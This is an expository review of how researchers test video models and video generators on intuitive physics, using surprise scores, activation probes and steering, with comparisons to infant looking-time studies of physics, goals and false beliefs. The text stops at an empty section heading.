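InfLevel (2022) uses real footage. In some of its scenes, the camera first shows whether a cup has a bottom, and then someone drops an object into it. The later footage looks the same for both kinds of cup, so a model must retain information from the opening shot to predict whether the object can fall through.

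Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind made Physical Concepts (2022) as a successor to their 2018 videos. In its continuity scene, a ball rolls behind two pillars and either appears in the gap between them or doesn't, like the toy rabbit that failed to appear in the window.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built *IntPhys 2*, the newest and hardest of the five, with a video game engine. It has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera that turns away from an object and back again. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick lies in the way, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise, it should roll straight on. Swapping the outcomes gives the two impossible videos.

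### Early systems with objects built in

The first systems to do well on such tests had a lot of structure built in. ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues published in 2019, used a learned neural network to turn each frame into a rough list of objects with their positions and sizes. A built-in physics simulator, of the kind used in video games, then moved the listed objects forward with some random variation. Surprise was high when the next frame was unlikely under all the simulated outcomes. ADEPT detected objects that vanished, appeared from nowhere or jumped while hidden, often about as well as people did.

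PLATO, the system that Piloto and colleagues published with Physical Concepts, had no built-in physics. It learned from simulated videos how objects move, and 28 hours of video were enough for it to show higher surprise at violations. But the researchers supplied outlines marking which pixels belonged to each object, and PLATO kept a separate description of each object. Comparison networks that received the same videos without this division into objects did much worse. Piloto and colleagues concluded that representing the world as objects was critical, in line with a long-standing view about infants.

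### What V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues tested whether a model could do without a physics simulator, object outlines or a component reserved for objects. They used V-JEPA, which has none of these. Its largest version learned from about two million videos of people doing sports, handling things and giving tutorials. During training, most of the hidden blocks covered the same part of the picture for the whole clip, so the model practised filling in missing regions rather than predicting the future as such.

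Even a network with random weights produces surprise scores, and these can beat guessing if the impossible videos differ superficially from the possible ones. Garrido and colleagues therefore ran 20 untrained networks through the same tests. The trained model scored the impossible video as more surprising in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, and was the only model they tested that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three. VideoMAEv2, which learned in a similar way but predicts missing pixels instead of missing representations, was only slightly better than the untrained networks.

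To see which rules accounted for this, they trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on tutorials alone. These are the rules on which it reliably beat the untrained networks, with average accuracy in per cent:

| Test set and rule | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys, continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys, shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP, support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
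| GRASP, gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP, object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP, continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP, inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel, object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

On GRASP, an untrained network scored between 54 and 58 per cent on these rules (the untrained column), so V-JEPA's 62 per cent on inertia is a gain of about 8 points from training, although it is 12 points above chance.

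V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are weak evidence about its understanding of physics, because V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time and the shot of the cup is no longer in its input when the object falls. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, probably because an object that falls through a cup and bounces on the table is harder to predict than one that stays inside.

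The GRASP failures are harder to explain away. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate may be too low to capture collisions, that objects rarely interact in the training videos, or that a system has to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. The failure on colour may only mean that the encoder discards colour.

V-JEPA also compared well with people on IntPhys. On the private test set, which has 3,600 videos per rule, Garrido and colleagues scored the largest model on one video at a time, using its maximum surprise. Its error rates were 19 per cent for permanence, 22 for shape and 30 for continuity, compared with 24, 26 and 38 per cent for crowd workers in an earlier study. Both the model and the workers did worse when the violation happened behind a screen, and did worst on hidden breaks in continuity.

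This resemblance to people depends on the measure of surprise. When Garrido and colleagues used the mean surprise instead, hidden breaks in continuity became the easiest of the three hidden violations for V-JEPA, with an error rate of 31 per cent against 39 per cent for the other two. The matching errors therefore do not show that the model and the people process the scenes in similar ways.

The source of the training videos mattered more than their quantity. Models trained only on short clips of hands moving objects scored close to chance, those trained on clips of activities such as basketball did better, and those trained on tutorials did best. The full set of tutorials contained about 15 years of footage, but a random 128 hours of it was enough for over 70 per cent accuracy on every IntPhys rule. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the model was shown those 128 hours roughly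 2,000 times.

A model with only 115 million weights achieved over 85 per cent accuracy on IntPhys pairs. Size made a larger difference on single videos, where the second-largest model's error rate was 40 to 42 per cent, barely better than guessing. The exact training task mattered little, as hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

### Different models, different methods

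The same study also tested two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which take in video as well as text. Both scored close to the untrained networks. However, Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's surprise, whereas they showed the language models both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. The gap in scores could therefore come from the model or the method, so we can't conclude that V-JEPA had learned some physics that the language models had not.

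Gemini might have had no expectation that a hidden ball persists, or it might have had one that did not affect its answer. Psychologists had the same problem with infants who look longer at an impossible event but do not search for a hidden toy. Garrido and colleagues had little choice but to rely on answers, since models like Gemini output only text and do not predict the next frame. Their comparison between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 is better controlled because they measured surprise in both models, although the two had learned from different videos.

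The scoring also put Gemini at a disadvantage. In 10 to 15 per cent of cases it declined to choose, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted this as an error. A model that declined that often and guessed the rest of the time would score about 43 to 45 per cent instead of 50. Qwen2-VL always chose, but it often gave each answer a probability close to 50 per cent.

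### Harder scenes and newer models

By 2025, V-JEPA had nearly exhausted IntPhys as a test. On IntPhys 2, which came out a few months later, the same family of models did little better than guessing. Bordes and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| Subject | Method | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | surprise | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
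| V-JEPA 2 | surprise | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | surprise | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | surprise | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | question | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | question | not reported | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | rating | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The scores on the main set are each model's best, usually from about a dozen runs with different settings. A model that guessed on the set's 506 pairs would average between 53 and 54 per cent on the best of twelve independent runs, so V-JEPA's score there is not evidence that it does better than chance. The held-out set avoids this problem because each model had only one run. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of that set's 172 pairs right, and a model that guessed would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

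These results don't necessarily mean the models lack the rules. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay out of sight for longer than in the earlier sets, and Bordes and colleagues name short-term memory as a notable possible cause of the drop. The moving camera doesn't seem to be the main problem, since V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did slightly better with it than without it. Classifiers trained on models' activations do only somewhat better than surprise. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55 to 68 per cent for such classifiers on single videos.

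Cosmos's score of 85 per cent on IntPhys suggests that a model can do well there without predicting abstract representations. Cosmos predicts frames in a compressed form designed for reconstructing the picture, and Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors. Its score is a problem for Garrido and colleagues' argument, based on V-JEPA's results and VideoMAEv2's failure, that predicting in a learned, abstract representation was the key to learning physical rules.

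Later versions of V-JEPA are not consistently better either. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), the large version of V-JEPA 2 scored 96.9 per cent on IntPhys and 53.0 on GRASP, while the larger "huge" version scored 88.5 and 65.1. Context length probably accounts for some of this variation. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed context length for every GRASP pair, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent, whereas Garrido and colleagues got 66 per cent by choosing the best length for each rule. A version of V-JEPA with extra training on video scored 55.6 per cent, and Time-JEPA itself, which also learns from physical measurements over time, scored 57.8. Garrido and colleagues found a much smaller drop with a fixed length, so other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed. Still, the GRASP result is clearly less secure than the IntPhys result.

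Bordes and colleagues showed multimodal models one video at a time and asked whether it was plausible. The wording of the prompt affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to answer yes or no than 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL could not follow the instruction to answer with a digit. Most models did worse when given more frames. When the researchers rendered the same scene three times with differences people could hardly see, some models changed their answers.

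People had the advantage of first watching ten videos in which nothing impossible happened, which gave them a sense of how the simulator's objects normally behave. The human score is also a majority vote of three raters. The multimodal models were not shown the introductory videos, although the researchers tried to compensate by giving them more detailed instructions and reporting each model's best run. The scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Multimodal models have improved greatly since then, so the near-chance results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would answer.

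### Video generators

If prediction teaches physics, models that generate realistic video might have learned a lot of it. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve video generators by comparing their denoising loss on possible and impossible videos of twelve scenarios, including colliding balls, a swinging pendulum, cloth, running water and shadows. The best generator, Hunyuan, had a lower loss on the impossible video in 43.6 per cent of comparisons, and the worst, AnimateDiff, in 60.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

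Error rates varied widely around these averages. The small version of CogVideoX had an error rate of 18 per cent for a shadow seen by an orbiting camera and 83 per cent for a cube hitting a pile of spheres. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50 per cent, so at 83 per cent the loss is responding to some systematic difference between the videos, but it is usually lower for the impossible one. Shadows and reflections produced the fewest errors on average and fluids the most. Many of the impossible videos just had their frames in the wrong order, so not every violation was strictly about physics.

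Yuan and colleagues report that larger models did consistently better. Wan's error rate fell from 48.0 per cent in its small version to 43.8 per cent in its large one, but CogVideoX's rose from 48.2 to 49.8 per cent. They also ran nine of the generators on IntPhys. Hunyuan correctly identified the impossible video about 70 per cent of the time, and the other eight did so between 49 and 56 per cent of the time. These scores are far below V-JEPA's, but denoising loss and prediction error are different measures, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models.

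### Colour changes, teleported objects and a falling ball

*LeWorldModel* tested a model with only 15 million weights that predicts the next frame's representation from the current one and the action taken. The tests used three simulated settings: a dot that moves between two rooms, a disc that pushes a T-shaped block, and a robot arm that lifts a cube. Halfway through some videos an object jumped to a random place, and halfway through others it changed colour. The colour changes were a control for surprise at any sudden change in the picture.

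Surprise rose sharply for the jumps in all three settings, and the increase was statistically significant. The increase for the colour changes was smaller and not significant. In two comparison models, surprise also rose for both kinds of change in the two simpler settings, but neither model responded consistently to either kind in the setting with the cube. The researchers concluded that LeWorldModel was more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

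A significant result for jumps and a non-significant one for colours don't establish that the model responds differently to the two. That would require comparing the responses directly. It also isn't obvious that a sudden colour change should count as merely visual, since balls don't turn from red to blue on their own. GRASP treats failing to notice such a change as an error, and by that standard LeWorldModel's weak response to colour is a failure to learn a rule.

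Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made the comparison more carefully. They adjusted each colour change to alter the pixels about as much as a wrong action would. Giving LeWorldModel the wrong action raised its error, so the model was using the action to predict. But at the two larger sizes of change, a new colour raised the error more. In DINO-WM, one of the comparison models, colour had about sixteen times the effect of the action.

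They also tested the largest V-JEPA 2 in a way that comes close to the logic of the original infant experiments. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at the level of the platform or keeps falling. If V-JEPA 2 expected solid things to block each other and unsupported things to fall, its error should have been higher when the ball fell through the platform or stopped in mid-air at the opening than when it landed on the platform or fell through the opening.

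Across 256 versions of the scene, the average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the opening and on the platform. The model therefore seemed to pass the test over the opening and fail it on the platform, but it was responding to the same motion in both. Hristov and colleagues also set a threshold on separate scenes and used it to label single videos as possible or impossible. This method mislabelled about 69 per cent of the possible videos as impossible, including every video in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

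This could explain why V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on support in GRASP but showed no gain on solidity. A model whose surprise is higher when an object stops than when it falls will pass a test in which the impossible object hangs in the air and fail one in which it sinks through a floor. The explanation is speculative, because the two studies used different versions of V-JEPA and different scenes. A bias towards one kind of motion can produce a high score when the impossible outcome is always the same. It gives only 50 per cent on IntPhys, which groups videos in fours so that each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. The 98 per cent on IntPhys is therefore much better evidence of a learned rule than the 98 per cent on support.

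### Do infants need innate knowledge of objects?

The core knowledge hypothesis holds that humans have innate or very early-developing systems for representing objects, space, number and other agents. Elizabeth Spelke, who co-wrote the drawbridge study, is its best-known proponent. One argument for it is that infants have expectations about objects before they seem to have had much chance to learn them. ADEPT and PLATO fitted this view well, since both needed built-in representations of objects.

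Garrido and colleagues argue from V-JEPA that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge. The model started with random weights and no concept of an object, and it learned to predict that hidden things persist only by filling in missing parts of videos. The result from training on 128 hours of video strengthens their argument, because an infant is awake for that long within its first few weeks.

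Defenders of core knowledge can reply that showing something can be learned doesn't show how infants acquire it. Birds could in principle learn their songs from recordings, but we would have to study a given species to find out whether it does. Some of the evidence for innate knowledge also comes from newly hatched chicks, which recognise objects when they have hardly seen any, and no result about a trained network can explain that away.

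Another reply is that the training differs from an infant's experience. No infant watches the same 128 hours of video about 2,000 times. People who film tutorials also point the camera at the objects that matter and keep them in view, which may partly substitute for an innate system. Garrido and colleagues propose testing models on video that resembles what infants see. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests that video of any kind may not be enough.

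A defender of core knowledge can also point out that V-JEPA failed to learn solidity, which is one of the central principles in Spelke's account and part of what the drawbridge study tests. V-JEPA showed no gain on solidity in GRASP, and its successor had a larger prediction error when a ball landed on a platform than when it fell through. Prediction from video has so far replaced only some of core knowledge, mostly in simple scenes.

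I think Garrido and colleagues are right about a narrower point.

A network has now learned by watching that hidden objects persist, which greatly weakens the argument that infants must be born with this expectation because nobody could learn it that way. The same argument about solidity is not yet weaker, and Garrido and colleagues suggest that a learner may have to push, drop and stack things before it can predict what happens when they meet.

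## Local surprise and activation probes in video models

Hristov and colleagues found with the falling ball that prediction error can follow an object's motion instead of the rule under test. Any high score on matched pairs could have a similar cause. A violation usually occupies a few patches of the picture for a few frames, so error averaged over the whole video comes mostly from the background and other movement. Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring surprise only where and when the violation happens, or by looking for information about the violation in the network's activations.

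### Scoring only the violation

Xu and Cai took the first approach with four V-JEPA models. For each matched pair, they found the first frame in which the relevant object looks different in the two videos. From that frame on, they outlined the object in both videos and marked every pixel that belongs to it in one video but not the other. If a ball emerges from behind a pillar in the possible video but not in the impossible one, the marked pixels are the ones that show the ball. V-JEPA divides a video into patches that are 16 pixels square and two frames long, so they selected every patch that overlaps the marked area. The local score is the model's error on those patches in the impossible video minus its error on the same patches in the possible one. The whole-video score is the same difference calculated over all the patches that the model predicts.

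Two of the models were trained on video from cameras worn on children's heads. One learned from SAYCam, which has about 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. Xu and Cai trained the other themselves on BabyView, a newer set with about 868 hours from children aged 6 to 36 months. The remaining two were large V-JEPA models trained on millions of clips, mostly from the internet.

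They compared the two scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, using the BabyView model after 10,000 of its 83,250 training steps:

| | Whole-video score right | Whole-video score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score right | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The local and whole-video scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 29 per cent. In one pair, the error on the marked patches was 0.069 higher for the impossible video, but the average over all patches was 0.017 lower, so error outside the violation made the whole-video score wrong. In another, the local score was wrong by 0.032, and the whole-video score was right by 0.0007 only because of error outside the violation.

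However, neither score did better than guessing. The local score was right on 71 of the 150 pairs and the whole-video score on 66, so the table describes a model that had learned little about these rules. The table also comes from an unusual point in training, since the two scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs before training and at the end, but on only about 59 per cent around step 12,000.

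It is more worrying when a model does well by the whole-video score but not by the local one. On the continuity pairs, the model trained on SAYCam was right about 80 per cent of the time by the whole-video score and 54 per cent by the local one. A researcher who had only the first score would have concluded that this model expects objects to move along continuous paths. The older of the two large V-JEPA models did better by the local score, rising from about 68 per cent to 73. If the 150 pairs divide evenly among the five rules, there are 30 for continuity, so the SAYCam model's drop is about eight pairs and the V-JEPA model's gain is one or two. On the rule about inertia, all four models scored below 50 per cent by either measure.

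Local scoring can also give the wrong result. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a higher error on the marked patches of the *possible* video. Xu and Cai suspect, but have not tested, that this is because those patches contain a moving object in the possible video and none in the impossible one. The marked area is by definition where the two videos differ, so it will often contain an object in one and bare floor in the other, and the floor is easier to predict. IntPhys swaps the endings between its two pairs, so averaging the local score over both would cancel the difference between object and floor.

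Local scoring may also be too strict. V-JEPA's encoder combines information from the whole clip, so the representation of a patch of floor can change when a ball next to it vanishes. In the two large models, the differences spread well beyond the marked patches. Error outside the marked area may be a response to the violation, so the SAYCam model's 80 per cent could partly reflect a real response too. Scoring regions of the same size elsewhere in the frame would help to settle this.

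The location of surprise matters in practice because some engineers now train video generators with a reward for low V-JEPA prediction error. A generator can earn that reward by producing a still background, which is easy to predict. *PhysForce* (2026) therefore describes a reward that counts the error only in regions that undergo a relevant change and filters out videos with too little or too much motion.

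### Training on a child's view

The SAYCam model comes from *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, which examines whether the kind of video matters more than the amount. The model scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE model trained on the same recordings scored 53 per cent, a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54 per cent, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 per cent.

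The researchers also plotted surprise frame by frame. In the pairs they examined, the curves for the possible and impossible videos had nearly the same shape, so the verdict depended on a very small gap between the averages. They concluded that scoring by average surprise is "highly sensitive to noise". This fits what Xu and Cai found a year later, since a shadow can easily produce a difference of 0.0007 between two averages.

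Their results are not evidence for or against their suggestion that models need more than video, such as a record of the child's own movements. Even V-JEPA 2 scores close to chance on this test, so models trained on good and bad data will get similar scores. The SAYCam model also had very little training. According to Xu and Cai, the released version had processed about 467,000 two-second clips, or 260 hours, so it cannot have processed all 472 hours of recordings even once. The older large V-JEPA had processed almost 600 times as many clips.

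### Reading the activations

Prediction error can also miss information in the network. V-JEPA's surprise depends only on the encoder's final output and the predictor's estimate of it. If an earlier layer encodes that a ball has vanished but later layers drop this information, the error will not change.

An *activation probe* looks for such information directly. The researcher runs the network on videos labelled possible or impossible, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to recover the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the classifier is a weighted sum:

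score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, usually averaged over all patches, and the w's and b are numbers the researcher fits to some of the videos. A positive score means "impossible". The probe's accuracy on videos left out of the fitting measures how well a weighted sum of that layer's activations separates possible from impossible videos.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 using IntPhys videos. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for the first third of the network, jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent, then declined towards the output. Accuracy jumped similarly in the largest VideoMAEv2, although Garrido and colleagues had found its surprise scores only slightly better than those of untrained networks. So a probe can separate possible from impossible videos using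 a network's activations even when the network's prediction error barely differs between them.

The distinction may not be specific to physics. Joseph and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a video's frames were in the wrong order, and these improved at about the same depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying still images did not. The middle layers may encode whether a sequence is coherent over time, and a vanishing ball is one of many things that can break that coherence.

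### Do video generators know more than they show?

Probing a diffusion model is harder, because it normally starts from noise and has no activations for a video that already exists. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, researchers recorded these activations by running the model's denoising steps backwards, from a real or simulated video in the model's compressed format to noise. Running the model forwards from that noise reproduced the original video with minor flaws. The researchers applied this method to three generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, and trained linear probes on every layer.

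On single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81 per cent across all layers of Wan and 71 per cent across all layers of a large V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues found almost no usable information in the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers, which lowers its average, so the gap doesn't show that Wan has the better grasp of physics. Wan's best layer reached 89 per cent, which is within the range Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2's better layers, although the two studies differ in their videos and procedures.

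The probe's accuracy depended on how closely the backward steps followed the model's path. With 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent, although the reconstructed video still looked right. The activations also contained more detailed information than whether a video was possible. In videos of a thrown ball, a linear readout recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its initial velocity nearly as well.

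The paper's subtitle is *When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show*, but its researchers measured only what the models "know". They did not score the physics of videos generated by the same models, and instead cite other studies in which generators fail at simple mechanics outside the situations they were trained on. The nearest comparison is with Yuan and colleagues' denoising losses, which for the small versions of Wan and CogVideoX separated possible from impossible videos hardly better than guessing. That is a gap between activations and surprise, measured on different scenes, and it is little evidence about what the models generate.

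Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for hidden knowledge of this kind and mostly failed to find it. At each step of denoising, a diffusion model computes a draft of its final output from its activations. If a probe does better on the activations than on the draft, the draft may still hold the same information in a form the probe can't read. Ghorbani tested this with models that generate human motion from a sentence, because the physics of the motion can be calculated exactly from the positions of the joints.

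Ghorbani found that activations a fifth of the way through denoising predicted how balanced the finished figure would be no better than the draft did, once both had equally flexible and equally well-tuned readouts. With several runs pooled, the draft accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in balance and the activations for 86, and adding the activations to the draft did not improve the prediction. An earlier comparison had seemed to show hidden knowledge in the activations, because a linear probe on them accounted for 84 per cent of the variation while balance calculated from the draft accounted for 78.

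The one clear exception was the rate at which a jumping figure falls, where adding the activations raised the share from 35 to 43 per cent. This gain had almost disappeared by the time denoising was 60 per cent complete, so the model's activations briefly contained information that its draft did not yet show.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that a linear probe on Wan's compressed input was right 50 per cent of the time, and infers that the network itself constructs the information about plausibility. Ghorbani also rechecked this claim, by dividing the compressed frames into a four-by-four grid and calculating how much each cell changed from one frame to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. A linear readout of these amounts picked the impossible IntPhys video in 78 per cent of pairs, so the information was already in the input. Linear readouts of the compressed frames missed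 it, even when they kept the frames in order, because a weighted sum of the values cannot give the size of a change regardless of its direction. The network may still make the information much easier to read, since Ghorbani's readout was right only 62 per cent of the time on single videos.

### Linear, nonlinear and temporal probes

If the choice of readout can make information seem to appear or vanish, it helps to try several on the same activations. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared three probes. The linear probe works as described above. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network that receives the same averaged activations. The temporal probe receives each patch's activations separately, so it can compare one moment with another.

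They used two test sets. For IntPhys 2, they counted a group of four videos as correct only if both possible videos scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which a guesser would achieve one time in six. The other set was an adapted version of Minimal Video Pairs, which draws on InfLevel, GRASP and IntPhys. There the probe had to label both videos of a pair correctly, and guessing would succeed one time in four. These are the percentages correct at the best of four depths:

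| Model | IntPhys 2: linear | Nonlinear | Temporal | Minimal pairs: linear | Nonlinear | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
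| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

The ranking of the models depends on the probe. VideoMAE ranks worst on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and best with a temporal one. A claim such as "V-JEPA represents physics better than VideoMAE" therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies the probe.

On IntPhys 2, where surprise scores were close to chance, the temporal probes classified between 64 and 83 per cent of single videos correctly in one training run, compared with 55 to 68 per cent for the linear probes in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. The models seem to retain a good deal of information about these scenes that their prediction error does not reflect. The exact scores are uncertain because the test portion had only 51 groups and V-JEPA 2's temporal score had a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs.

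As a control, Punzo and colleagues retrained the temporal probes with scrambled labels. Scores on IntPhys 2 fell to between 8 and 20 per cent, about chance, so the probes had not simply memorised the videos. They also replaced each video with one repeated frame, which lowered every score on both test sets. Shuffling the frames usually lowered scores too, but V-JEPA 2.1's temporal probe scored exactly the same on IntPhys 2. This is reasonable for some violations, because an object that appears in two colours has changed colour whatever the order. But the order should matter for telling whether a ball hit a brick or rolled through it.

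### What labels add and what they cost

A surprise score requires no examples of impossible events. Any expectation it measures comes from the model's ordinary training, just as an infant's expectations in the laboratory come from what it has learned at home. The drawback is that the score combines the effects of texture, motion and object size with the effect of the violation in a single number.

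A probe can pick out the violation from all of this because it is trained on labelled examples. Using one is more like teaching an infant, with hundreds of marked examples, to pick out the events an experimenter calls impossible than like watching where the infant looks. The infant might learn the task without having expected anything beforehand. A probe might also learn a feature that merely correlates with the label. Ghorbani's readout used no network except the one that compresses the video, yet it found most of the impossible IntPhys videos from the amount of local change between frames. A probe on a network's activations could be relying on the same cue.

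Scrambled labels don't rule this out, because scrambling breaks the label's link to the shortcut as well as its link to the physics. A better control is to apply an equally flexible readout to the input, as Ghorbani did, or to an untrained network. Another is to train the probe on one kind of violation and test it on a different kind. A probe that had learned a general category of "impossible" should still work.

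Some indirect evidence suggests it would not. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained separate linear probes for the three IntPhys rules on a small VideoMAE. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and the directions for the three rules were 76 to 86 degrees apart. At 90 degrees, moving along one direction leaves the other probe's score unchanged. The probes had few training videos, so the angles are rough, but they suggest this network has no single signal for impossibility.

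### Does the network use what a probe can read?

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, and *used* if changing it changes the network's predictions. Information can be decodable with perfect accuracy without being used. For example, most digital photographs contain the date they were taken, which a program can read, but editing that date would not alter the picture. Punzo and colleagues state that their results concern only what is decodable.

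Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses some information. Alam tried this by *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs. Alam used the direction of the probe at layer 5 of VideoMAE, where probe accuracy was highest, at 70 per cent. Adding five units of this vector raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.6 to 1, and subtracting five units lowered it to about 0. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable".

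The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the probability came from the same probe that supplied the vector. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so adding a positive multiple of the weights to the activations must raise it, whatever the rest of the network does. Alam also added the vector at each layer in turn, and the probe's verdicts changed at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11. Alam takes this as evidence that the relevant representation is in and before layer 5. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layers 6 to 11, so adding the vector at those later layers could not have affected the verdicts. The only informative result is that changes made in the first few layers still affected layer 5. VideoMAE was trained to fill in missing pixels, and Alam did not test whether steering changed what it filled in.

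Joseph and colleagues made a more careful attempt at steering, using the direction in which a ball moves. Steering along a single probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target. They then trained further probes, each on what remained after removing the directions of the earlier ones. Steering along all of them together brought the error below half a degree, so the network evidently spreads this information over dozens of dimensions. They also disabled the parts of V-JEPA 2's middle layers that compare neighbouring patches and frames. Depending on how they did this, a probe's accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78 per cent to between 52 and 62, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. This locates the computation that makes the information available, but they measured the outcome with a probe in both experiments, so neither shows that the network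 goes on to use the information.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* comes closest to measuring an effect on output. The researchers added noise to one layer of a generator at a time, then used their probes to judge how plausible the resulting video was. In Wan, noise had the largest effect in layers 3 to 5, while the probes were most accurate at layer 22. If the network relied on plausibility in the form that the probes read, noise at layer 22 should have had the largest effect. However, noise in an early layer disturbs everything computed after it, so the less plausible videos may just be worse in general.

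A more decisive test would remove all the dimensions of V-JEPA's activations that separate possible from impossible videos (about 20, by Joseph and colleagues' estimate), then measure its prediction error on matched pairs. If the difference in error between the two videos in a pair shrank while the error on ordinary videos stayed the same, the network would be using that information to predict. None of the three studies ran this test.

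## Agents, goals and false beliefs

An observer can predict where a ball will roll from physics alone, but to predict where a person will reach, the observer also needs to know what the person wants and sometimes what the person wrongly believes. Psychologists have used looking times to test whether infants expect people to act on goals and beliefs, and researchers have based tests of machines on two of those studies.

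### Two infant studies

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes Amanda Woodward's 1998 study of goals. Infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. The toys then changed places, so the hand had to reach right to get the ball. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though they had already seen it reach left many times. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. The infants seem to have expected the hand to go to the same object rather than the same place. Nine-month-olds did not react this way when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, so the expectation did not extend to everything that moves towards a toy.

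False beliefs are harder to test. In the standard task for older children, an experimenter acts out a story in which one doll hides a toy and leaves, then a second doll moves it. The experimenter asks where the first doll will look. Four-year-olds usually name the old hiding place, while most three-year-olds name the place where the toy really is. Many psychologists concluded that children do not understand false beliefs until they are about four. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) tried a nonverbal version of the task.

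In their experiment, 56 infants saw an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then reach into that box on two more trials. Each infant next saw one of four changes:

| Condition | What the actor saw | Where the toy ended up | Where she should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | The yellow box moved and came back | Green box | Green box |
| True belief, yellow | The toy moved to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box |
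| False belief, green | Nothing, as the doors were shut while the toy moved | Yellow box | Green box |
| False belief, yellow | The toy moved to the yellow box, but not its return | Green box | Yellow box |

Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and held still until the infant looked away. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into a box she had no reason to think held the toy.

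An infant who expected her to go wherever the toy really was would have reacted the opposite way in both false-belief conditions. An infant who just found an unfamiliar reach interesting would have looked longer at any reach into the yellow box. That would match the result in the third row of the table but not the fourth, so much of the argument depends on the fourth row, which had 14 infants, seven for each reach.

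The infants could still have been using a simpler rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon discuss this possibility but prefer their own reading, partly because infants in their other experiments could predict an actor's search when she had to work out the toy's location from clues.

### Attempts to replicate the false-belief result

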